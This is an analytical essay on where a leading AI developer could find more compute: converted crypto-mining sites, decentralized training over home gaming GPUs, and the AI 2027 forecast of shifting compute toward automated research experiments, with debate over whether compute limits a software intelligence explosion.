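The electricity used for mining may be more useful to AI than the cards. McDonald estimates that Ethereum's power use peaked at 3.3 GW in May 2022, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6 GW. OpenAI ran about 900 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2025, so 3.3 GW could power about 3 million H100e of chips like OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a total of over 10 GW for more than 15 million H100e, a ratio that would raise the estimate to about 5 million. Both estimates are at least three times what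 the cards themselves could provide.

Much of Ethereum's power, however, went to small miners in thousands of homes and garages, where a data center can't use it. Bitcoin mining is more industrial and more concentrated, so Bitcoin mining companies own some of the most useful power connections, even though their chips are the least useful.

Core Scientific, a leading example, is a Bitcoin miner trying to become a traditional data-center operator, according to Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets*. By the end of 2024, it had agreed to supply CoreWeave with more than 500 megawatts. At 900 H100e per megawatt, that would support about 450,000 H100e, one and a half times as much as Colossus 1.

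Contracted power can take years to come into use at a data center. At the same date, CoreWeave was using a little over 360 megawatts across all 32 of its data centers, out of about 1.3 gigawatts under contract, and it expected to bring the rest into service "over the coming years". Even if all the power in use had been at Core Scientific's sites, well over 100 megawatts of that agreement would not yet have been in use.

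A mining hall lacks much of what an AI data center needs. AI chips sit closer together and give off more heat in a small space, so CoreWeave's newer sites use liquid cooling where possible. The operator also has to build the network almost from nothing, because mining machines send and receive very little data. CoreWeave says that a cluster of 32,000 chips can require about 600 miles of fiber cable and 80,000 connections. Backup power matters more too. A ten-minute outage costs a miner ten minutes of income, but it may erase an AI developer's recent progress in a training run or cut off its customers.

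How much time a mining site saves depends on what would otherwise have been the slowest step. Since the waits for power, a building and chips can overlap, the delay is roughly

longest of (power, building, chips) + installation.

Suppose a new site needs three years to get power, one and a half years for a building and half a year for chips, all in parallel, followed by three months of installation. The site would then take three and a quarter years. A mining site that already has power and needs a year of rebuilding would take one and a quarter years, which saves two years. If power at the new site took only one year, the building would be the slowest step, and using the mining site would save only six months. The one year of rebuilding is an assumption, and a mining site that needs entirely new buildings would save less time.

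The developer still has to wait for chips in both cases. Converting a site redirects its electricity but adds no AI compute until new chips arrive. If chips are the bottleneck, those installed at a former mine are unavailable to other data centers. Conversion adds compute sooner only when chips would otherwise sit in a warehouse for lack of power, as Musk said Tesla's would have done.

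## Training a model on gaming graphics cards over the internet

Gamers own roughly ten times as many graphics cards as Ethereum's miners gave up in 2022, and many of the gamers' cards are newer and faster. The cards are in homes and connected only through the internet, which is far too slow for ordinary training. Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication, and several groups have used these methods to build language models on scattered machines, though the largest confirmed runs used data-center chips.

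### How many gaming cards there are

Manufacturers shipped 11.5 million graphics cards for PCs in the last quarter of 2025, according to Jon Peddie Research figures reported by I-Connect007. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026. If manufacturers ship 12 million a quarter and owners keep each card for four years, about 190 million are in use. The four-year life is an assumption, but the result is close to Peddie's forecast of 193 million cards in use by 2030.

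Valve surveys the hardware of people who use Steam, its game store. HotHardware reports that in July 2026, 25.9% of the surveyed systems had 16 gigabytes of graphics memory and 25.3% had 8. The site suspects a quirk in the survey, because older and cheaper cards still dominate. PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* also reports that Valve had to fix an error in how the survey recorded memory. Counting card models is therefore safer than relying on the memory figures.

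The table applies the Steam shares of six Nvidia models to a stock of 190 million cards. The shares for the RTX 5090 and 5080 come from The FPS Review's *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey*. The others are from July, reported by HotHardware, TweakTown and Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs*. The speeds come from Nvidia's specifications. For its newest cards, Nvidia advertises a 4-bit speed and assumes the chip can skip half the numbers, so the table divides that figure by four.

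| Card | Memory (GB) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Steam share | Cards (million) | Total (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, for comparison | 80 | 1,979 | | | |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 838 | 0.41% | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| RTX 5080 | 16 | 450 | 1.37% | 2.6 | 0.59 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 16 | 352 | 1.78% | 3.4 | 0.60 |
| RTX 5070 | 12 | 247 | 3.62% | 6.9 | 0.86 |
| RTX 4060 | 8 | 121 | 3.63% | 6.9 | 0.42 |
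| RTX 3060 | 12 | 102 | 3.88% | 7.4 | 0.38 |

The four RTX 50 models add up to about 2.4 million H100e, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Adding them to that fleet would give a k of 2.4, equal to seven and a half months of fourfold yearly growth. The six models make up only 15% of Steam's systems. If the other cards are half as fast on average, the whole stock holds about 12 million H100e, as much as the lower estimate of all AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. Adding the whole stock to OpenAI's fleet would give a k of 8, or 18 months of growth. This estimate is very rough, partly because Steam also surveys laptops, which Peddie's count of cards leaves out.

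Even a correct total would be a poor guide to how much training the cards could do. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter itself, its correction and the records that the training method keeps. A model with 10 billion parameters needs 160 gigabytes, the combined memory of two H100s or ten RTX 5080s. The cards are also unavailable when their owners switch off their computers or play games on them.

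Home gaming computers fall furthest short of data center hardware in the speed of their connections. Chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in one data center exchange tens, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits (0.0075 gigabytes) per second, thousands of times slower than the link between two servers.

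### The time it takes to exchange a model

The most common way to split training across machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. At every step, each machine calculates a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for each parameter. The machines then average their gradients and make the same change to every copy.

For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, the gradient takes up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending it at 100 megabits per second takes about 27 minutes. Uploads alone would take five years over a run of 100,000 steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) makes the same calculation for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) on ordinary home connections and gets 5,000 years.

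The machines can wait longer between exchanges. If they take H steps between exchanges, each step takes c seconds and each exchange takes x seconds, the share of time they spend computing is

H × c ÷ (H × c + x).

Suppose a step takes 20 seconds and an exchange takes 1,600. The machines spend about 1% of their time computing if they make an exchange after every step, 56% if they make one every 100 steps, and 86% if they make one every 500 steps. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges because each learns from different data, and the training method has to combine them without losing what they learned.

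### Training apart and averaging the changes

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way to do this at Google DeepMind. One round goes as follows:

1. Every machine starts with the same parameters, θ, and its own part of the data.
2. Each machine trains alone for H steps with AdamW, a standard training method, and arrives at its own parameters, θᵣ.
3. It subtracts the new parameters from the old ones to get its overall change, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
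4. The machines exchange their changes and average them to get Δ.
5. All of them make the same outer update, θ(new) = θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the update, and the next round begins.

If a parameter starts at 5.0 and three machines move it to 4.6, 4.7 and 4.2, they have lowered it by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, an average of 0.5. When α is 1, the new value is 4.5, the plain average of the three results. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the new update, so the model moves faster in directions that stay consistent from round to round.

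Douillard and colleagues found that training this way on eight workers performed as well as fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. But Epoch AI interprets a 2025 follow-up as showing that going from one node to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need six times the compute of a centralized run to match its performance, so they would do the work of about 1,700 centralized nodes. That extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, but a network of gaming PCs would need even more nodes.

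### Sending less and splitting the model

Machines can also compress what they send by rounding each number to fewer bits or by sending only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) does both. Its method divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits (64 × 14) instead of 131,072 (4,096 × 32), about 146 times fewer. Each machine adds what it didn't send to its next set of changes, so small but persistent corrections eventually get through.

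Even with compression, every machine, or group of machines in one place, needs enough memory to hold a complete copy of the model. Avraham and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, avoid this by splitting the model across machines. Each machine holds a few layers, receives the previous machine's intermediate results and passes its own to the next. During the correction phase, data flows in the opposite direction.

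Without compression, this would also be too slow. Pluralis's model represents each token as 5,120 numbers. At two bytes per number, a sequence of 4,096 tokens comes to 336 megabits, which takes 1.7 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. A typical contributor's machine needed less than 0.3 seconds to process the sequence. Pluralis designed the layers so that their outputs could always be represented by far fewer numbers, which cut the traffic a hundredfold.

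This bottleneck matters less for larger models. Doubling the width of a model doubles the data that passes between machines but roughly quadruples the arithmetic, so each machine spends more of its time computing.

Pluralis had several machines hold copies of the same layers. To keep the copies in agreement, the machines averaged 5% of their parameters in the background every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps. When a machine dropped out, the others kept running.

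### The runs so far

The total compute of a training run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The table uses this formula for Consilience and Covenant-72B, Epoch's figure for INTELLECT-1, and Pluralis's own measurement for Pluralis-8B.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100s in total |
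| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 nodes with at least eight B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 contributors' nodes and 44 of Pluralis's own |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with DiLoCo. Its nodes computed for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging changes, so they were computing about 82% of the time. The model was weak, scoring 32.7% when Lidin and colleagues tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Consilience, from Nous Research, scored 24.2%.

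Covenant-72B did much better, scoring 67.1%. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6% but beat Covenant-72B on several other tests. So a model trained over the internet can match a centralized model of similar size from 2023. The two models learned from different data, though, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the training method.

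Covenant's nodes computed for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged changes for an average of 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues say they capped each node at 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Those caps are hard to reconcile with the 70-second average. Under the published compression settings, one node's changes would come to about 2 gigabytes, which would take well over two minutes to upload at the capped speed, and each node also had to download everyone else's. The real links may have been faster, or the compressed changes smaller.

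Anyone could join Covenant's run, but participants were expected to have at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-center chips with about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100. Seventeen nodes of that size are equivalent to about 340 H100s, or 2% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a competing company, disputes this in a press release, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit connections. A larger model isn't necessarily a larger run, because the compute also depends on the number of training tokens. 0G Labs has begun to retrain the model in public and promises to release it.

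Pluralis-8B, which trained for 40 days in May and June 2026, comes closest to testing gaming hardware. Pluralis limited outside contributors to consumer and workstation cards plus one data-center card, the L40S. The RTX 4090 and 5090 made up 55% of the 330 nodes that took part over the run. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of peak speed, it processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s would have. The model's training error stayed close to that of a centralized comparison run, even though outside nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times.

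At its busiest, the network had a peak speed of 39,749 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion, so the network equaled about 40 H100s, or about 25 after accounting for the loss of efficiency. Renting 25 H100s for 40 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $48,000.

Even this run relied less on gamers than you might expect from the number of contributors. Pluralis ran the first and last parts of the model entirely on its own machines, which held 30% of the network's computing power. It also supplied four nodes for each of the five parts in between. If those were as fast as its others, Pluralis provided more than half of the total. Contributors needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit download speed. Of the RTX 50 cards in the table above, only the 5090, found in 0.41% of Steam's systems, has enough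 graphics memory. The median contributor had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming PC, so many of the cards were probably in servers or professional workstations.

### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch gave for those runs, so it did not close the gap.

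Epoch also found that these projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about twentyfold a year, while frontier training runs grew fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect had described in a report about fifteen months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, roughly the same as for frontier runs. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't support the twentyfold rate.

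Epoch doesn't expect bandwidth to stop this growth. It calculated that heavier compression could allow a model eight times the size of INTELLECT-1. Since larger models also need more training data, training one that size could use about 64 times as much compute. Covenant-72B is almost that large but was trained on little more data, so it used only about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Collecting enough chips may be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth.

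Epoch looked at two large networks to judge how many chips such networks could collect. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin's miners have built about $30 billion of infrastructure. The same money spent on AI hardware would pay for roughly a gigawatt data center, which could train a frontier model.

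Epoch concludes from these cases that training runs over the internet could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their current rate of growth could last three to six years. That duration looks too long, because at twentyfold a year even 5,000-fold growth takes only 2.8 years (ln 5,000 / ln 20). Epoch does not expect these projects to reach the frontier this decade.

### Reinforcement learning

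Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, since each can generate trial answers on its own. Prime Intellect did this in INTELLECT-2, training a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from more than 800 nodes, according to Epoch AI. A separate group of nodes did the training. Generating the answers took four times as much compute as the training, so about 80% of the total could be spread across the internet.

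The training nodes accepted answers from slightly outdated versions of the model, so generation could continue while a new version was on its way. Prime Intellect also threw out groups of answers that all scored the same, because the model can't learn from them.

The traffic also suits home connections, which usually download faster than they upload. An answer of 10,000 tokens is only a few dozen kilobytes and uploads almost instantly. Downloading each new version of the model takes much longer. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters is 64 gigabytes, which takes 85 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Epoch says the answers in such systems often come from a version two to five updates old. Without compression of the model, a home machine could stay within five updates only if each update took at least 17 minutes.

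Gaming cards are better at generating text than their H100e suggests, because the task depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on its arithmetic. An RTX 5090 reads its memory at 53% of the H100's speed, by Nvidia's specifications, though it does only 42% as much arithmetic. But the model has to fit in the card's memory. A 32-billion-parameter model doesn't fit in 32 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It does at half a byte, though that may make its answers somewhat worse. Several machines could also each hold part of a model, as in a Prime Intellect project to generate synthetic data, but then they must wait for each other.

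A leading developer training this way would also have to send its most valuable model to thousands of strangers' computers. Prime Intellect did not have this problem because it started from an openly available model. It trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralized cluster.

### Who could command the cards

The owners of gaming cards would have to volunteer, accept payment or obey an order.

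Volunteers can respond quickly. Pluralis filled all 60 places within two days and turned many people away for lack of room. But people tried to join from only 612 different internet addresses, while the world has perhaps 190 million suitable cards. Folding@home attracted far more people, but it was looking for new medicines, and a company trying to overtake its competitors could hardly expect the same generosity. At its peak, Folding@home was about as fast as 2,500 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic. The AI circuits in a modern card are much faster than the circuits Folding@home used, so the same number of volunteers could now provide several times as much computing power.

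Payment also attracts participants, though not necessarily gamers. Covenant's run paid participants through Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for computing work. At least 70 participants contributed, using data-center chips that others could have rented directly. At $2 per H100e-hour, the owner of an RTX 5070 would earn at most 25 cents an hour before electricity costs, and the owner of a 5090 about 85 cents. Much higher pay would attract more owners, but it would also lead people to buy new cards, as it did in cryptocurrency mining, and those cards have their own lead times.

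A state could in theory order citizens to run a training program. It would have to find the cards, keep the computers switched on, and stop their owners from tampering with the results. To match the 300,000 H100e at Colossus 1, it would need about 2.4 million RTX 5070s, even if slow connections didn't reduce their output. Orders to a few data-center owners would be much easier to enforce.

Someone has to run the network, no matter who supplies the cards. Pluralis decided which machines could join, assigned each a part of the model, and could exclude any that misbehaved. Covenant used an automated validator that tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and looked for signs of copying.

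*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community projects from companies that link several of their own data centers. Frontier developers are likely to be interested only in linking data centers, because they can afford more efficient hardware. According to Epoch AI, governments have reason to care about the community projects because rules that depend on finding large data centers cannot reach a model trained on scattered machines. Such a model would probably be well behind the frontier, though.

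So far, the gain for a leading developer would be negligible. Covenant's 340 H100e would have increased OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 by 0.02%, which is what a fleet that quadruples every year adds in a little over an hour. Pluralis's entire network would have matched about nine minutes of that growth.

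## AI 2027's forecast of a developer that turns its compute to automated research

A leading developer that wanted faster research could gain far more by changing how it uses its own chips than by adding scattered gaming cards, which would contribute almost nothing to its compute. The most explicit account of such a change is in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Romeo Dean wrote its compute forecast in April 2025 and modeled the leading developer on OpenAI.

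| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External service | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Average fleet (million H100e) | 0.25 | 4 | 15 |

Dean calls this division "a best guess not an informed forecast". He was more confident about the fleet's size, and that forecast has held up so far. He expected the leading developer to use an average of 1 million H100e in 2025. Epoch AI's year-end estimates for OpenAI imply an average of about 0.9 million if growth was steady. Dean also expected the leader to have about 9% of the world's AI compute around the end of that year, and Epoch puts OpenAI's share of the operating stock at 10 to 15%.

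The shares change because Dean expects research labor to become plentiful once AI systems can do it. Experiments then become the bottleneck, so they get most of the compute taken from other uses. Running the AI researchers takes only 6% of the compute, since additional ones would have too little compute to test their ideas. That is still enough to run about 600,000 copies of the model in late 2027, each producing 430 tokens a second.

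In Dean's forecast, training's share of compute halves because the developer starts no large pre-training run in 2027. Pre-training is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The developer instead keeps improving the model it pre-trained in 2026, mostly through reinforcement learning. Customers get a smaller share because the developer delays releasing its best models and uses them for its own research.

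### What building adds and what diversion adds

AI 2027 forecasts that the developer's experiments will use 6% of 4 million H100e in 2026, or 240,000, and 35% of 15 million in late 2027, or 5.25 million, a 22-fold increase. Reallocation contributes more to this than new hardware, because the experiments' share grows 5.8-fold while the fleet grows 3.75-fold. Reallocation alone would give experiments 1.4 million H100e, and fleet growth alone would give them 0.9 million. The 5.8-fold increase in share is equivalent to about 15 months of compute growth at fourfold per year.

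Over the whole forecast, building new compute matters more than reallocating it. Between 2024 and late 2027, the developer's total compute grows 60-fold, while the share used for experiments grows less than ninefold. Dean places nearly all of the reallocation in 2027, when automated researchers can use the extra compute.

Most of this diversion is new chips going to experiments. External service uses 1.1 million H100e in 2026 and almost 2 million in late 2027, so customers have more compute than before despite their smaller share. Compute for training runs also nearly doubles, from 1.6 million to 3 million H100e. External service shrinks only in the last quarter of 2027, which Dean labels "racing", when it loses about a tenth of its compute.

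Like a developer that freezes its serving fleet, Dean's developer can avoid taking chips from existing users only if new chips keep arriving. If construction stopped at 4 million H100e, the developer could still give experiments 35% of its compute, but it would have to take away half of the chips used for training and more than half of those serving customers.

### How much compute experiments already use

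The 5.8-fold rise depends on experiments starting with a very small share of compute. Dean puts their share at 4% in 2024. Epoch AI's reconstruction of OpenAI's spending that year suggests a much larger share, with about $4.5 billion of the company's $6.8 billion compute bill, or 66%, going to research other than the final training runs of released models.

Much of the gap comes from differences in how the categories are defined. Epoch's 66% includes synthetic data and large runs whose results OpenAI never released, while Dean counts both separately from experiments. His four development categories (training runs, synthetic data, experiments and running AI researchers) add up to 65% of compute in 2024, fairly close to Epoch's 74% for research as a whole. His 40% for training runs is also close to the 44% that OpenAI labeled as training in its accounts.

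The two estimates differ most on how that training budget was used. Dean describes a pre-training run on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on the same number for two and a half months, which together take 650,000 chip-months. But 40% of a 250,000-chip fleet over a year is 1.2 million chip-months, so nearly half of the training budget isn't assigned to either run. Some of it probably went to trial runs, which Epoch would not count as final training.

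If experiments already had a larger share, diversion could add much less:

| Experiments' starting share | k if the share rises to 35% | Time equivalent at fourfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Dean's figure for 2026) | 5.8 | 15 months |
| 15% | 2.3 | 7 months |
| 30% | 1.2 | 6 weeks |

A broader definition of research has a similar effect. Dean's four development categories rise from 70% of compute in 2026 to 83% in late 2027, which gives a k of 1.2 and a time equivalent of about six weeks. OpenAI's actual budget leaves more room for reallocation, because serving customers took a larger share in 2025 than Dean expected. A rise from the 49–60% that OpenAI spent on research that year to 83% would give a k of 1.4 to 1.7 and a time equivalent of three to four and a half months.

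Most of the gain in the forecast comes from moving compute between kinds of research. The share used for training runs falls by 20 percentage points, and the share used to serve customers falls by 15. Moving compute away from training benefits the developer only if more experiments are worth more to it than more training.

### How compute and labor combine in research

Economists study this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the improvement of algorithms as

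dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labor, whether human or AI. F is the research effort that K and L produce together, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The formula for effort is

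F(K, L) = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

γ is the weight on compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of compute puts a ceiling on research effort regardless of how much labor the developer adds. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling but gives less than a doubling for each doubling of labor alone.

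Suppose compute and labor have equal weights and the developer starts with one unit of each, so that research effort is 1.

| Change | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles, labor stays the same | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Labor doubles, compute stays the same | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| Labor grows 1,000-fold, compute stays the same | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |
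| Labor grows 1,000-fold, compute doubles | 4.0 | 45 | 335 |
| Labor grows 2,000-fold, compute stays the same | 2.0 | 45 | 655 |

σ makes little difference for a single doubling, but it matters a great deal once AI has multiplied research labor a thousandfold. If σ is 0.5, doubling compute at that point doubles research effort, while doubling labor again adds almost nothing. Diverting chips to experiments would then multiply research effort by the full factor of k. If σ is 2.58, doubling compute adds only about 1%, and the developer should use its chips to run more AI researchers instead.

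Dean's developer uses almost six times as much compute for experiments as for running AI researchers. That would be a strange choice if the AI researchers' labor could easily replace experiments.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will choose its mix according to

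ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where w is the wage of a researcher and r is the price of compute. If wages rise relative to the price of compute and companies respond by buying far more compute per employee, σ is high. Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

They then tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments at the scale of the developer's largest models, measured as experiment compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

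The results conflict because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier models grew faster than the price fell. An experiment the size of a frontier training run therefore became more expensive.

The second version changes what the AI 2027 forecast implies. If training runs grow as fast as the fleet, new chips do not increase the number of frontier-scale experiments, which then depends only on the ratio of experiment compute to training compute. In Dean's table, that ratio rises from 6/40 in 2026 to 35/20 in late 2027, or nearly twelvefold. The entire increase would come from diverting compute to experiments rather than from building more.

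Whitfill and Wu also worked out when AI researchers could set off a software-only takeoff:

- If σ is above 1, φ + λ must exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1.

They find the last condition implausible because, if it held, progress would accelerate explosively even with a fixed number of human researchers. So a software-only takeoff is plausible under their first estimate but not their second.

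Both estimates are uncertain. They rest on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experiment compute. They assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company throughout the decade, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio would not matter, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to such a change, because assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed.

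### Whether compute would stop a software-only takeoff

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute probably would not stop a takeoff in its early stages. He was responding to Epoch, which had cited an estimate of about 0.7 for σ, the elasticity of substitution, in American manufacturing. With equal weights on compute and labor, that value would cap research at about six times today's speed without more chips. Davidson thinks a cap below ten times is implausible for AI research. He prefers a range of −0.2 to 0 for the substitution parameter ρ, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1 and the cap at 32 times or higher.

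Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. Economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labor to equipment varies by about a factor of two, while a takeoff would multiply research labor by many powers of ten. Their estimates also cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one.

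Over longer periods, industries also reorganize around whatever input is plentiful, and estimates of σ move closer to 1. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. They might stop unpromising experiments early, learn more from small ones, or improve the software around a model without retraining it.

Davidson also argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a developer can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. A skeptic can reply that the useful experiments are those near the size of the largest models, which grow as algorithms improve. Davidson answers that the world's capacity for experiments of that size has shrunk over the past ten years, because training runs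 grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict compute limit on algorithmic progress but weaker evidence against a moderate one, because developers also hired many more researchers over those years, which could have hidden a slowdown.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight given to compute. At a ρ of −0.4, the ceiling is about 6 if compute has half the weight and 32 if it has a quarter. A developer that already has plenty of chips for each researcher would gain more from extra labor than the equal-weights calculation suggests. This may well describe current developers, because their compute has grown much faster than their staff.

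Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40%. Dean's scenario requires something close to the favorable end of Davidson's range. In AI 2027, research goes 50 times as fast in the third quarter of 2027 and 2,000 times as fast in the fourth. With ρ at −0.2, the 22-fold increase in experiment compute would raise Davidson's ceiling on the research speedup from 32 to about 700. To reach 2,000, Dean's developer would need labor to replace compute more easily than a ρ of −0.2 implies, or algorithms that let each experiment use much less compute.

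*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a less optimistic reply. In its analysis, a takeoff sustains itself only if the return to research effort, meaning the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort, exceeds 1. The paper assumes that the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) is 1 and gives compute two-thirds of the weight. Doubling labor alone then produces only a third as many doublings of efficiency as doubling both inputs, which puts the return below 1. Because data is lacking, the paper proposes experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. A developer could run these internally at modest cost, and the results would be more informative about σ than another regression on company accounts.

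Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides some direct evidence of how much compute discoveries have required. The paper catalogs 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute it took to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. OpenAI's fleet grew fourfold a year, so the number of such projects it could have run roughly doubled each year. The catalog covers only successes, so it doesn't show how much compute went into ideas that failed.

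More recent theory has not settled the matter. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, roughly calculated that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labor can replace human labor, but leaves for later work how a developer would divide compute among all its roles in research, which is the split Dean guessed at in the table.

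### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

In September 2026 both companies published their own measurements of their use of AI in research. There is little other evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary" disclosures.

OpenAI's figures fit the direction of Dean's forecast. Its agents worked fewer total hours than its human researchers until June, but three times as many in August. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's compute had also grown, which may explain part of the increase. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink, and Dean gives experiments a large share of compute for the same reason.

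The cost of running these agents gives a rough check on Dean's 4% for 2026. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 each, so the average was at least $940. Assuming the research organization had 2,000 people, they used at least $1.9 million a day in total. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 39,000 H100e, or 1% of the 4 million in Dean's forecast. OpenAI's prices presumably include a profit, which would make the true share lower, but very heavy users could make it considerably higher, so a share of a few percent is believable.

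OpenAI also reported moving compute within its research. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra models because they might be able to carry out cyberattacks. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while those assigned to reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17%, making up for about 85% of the decrease. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the reinforcement learning chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers reassigned most of the freed compute within a week, but they were moving it between similar jobs, which is easier than turning a serving fleet over to experiments.

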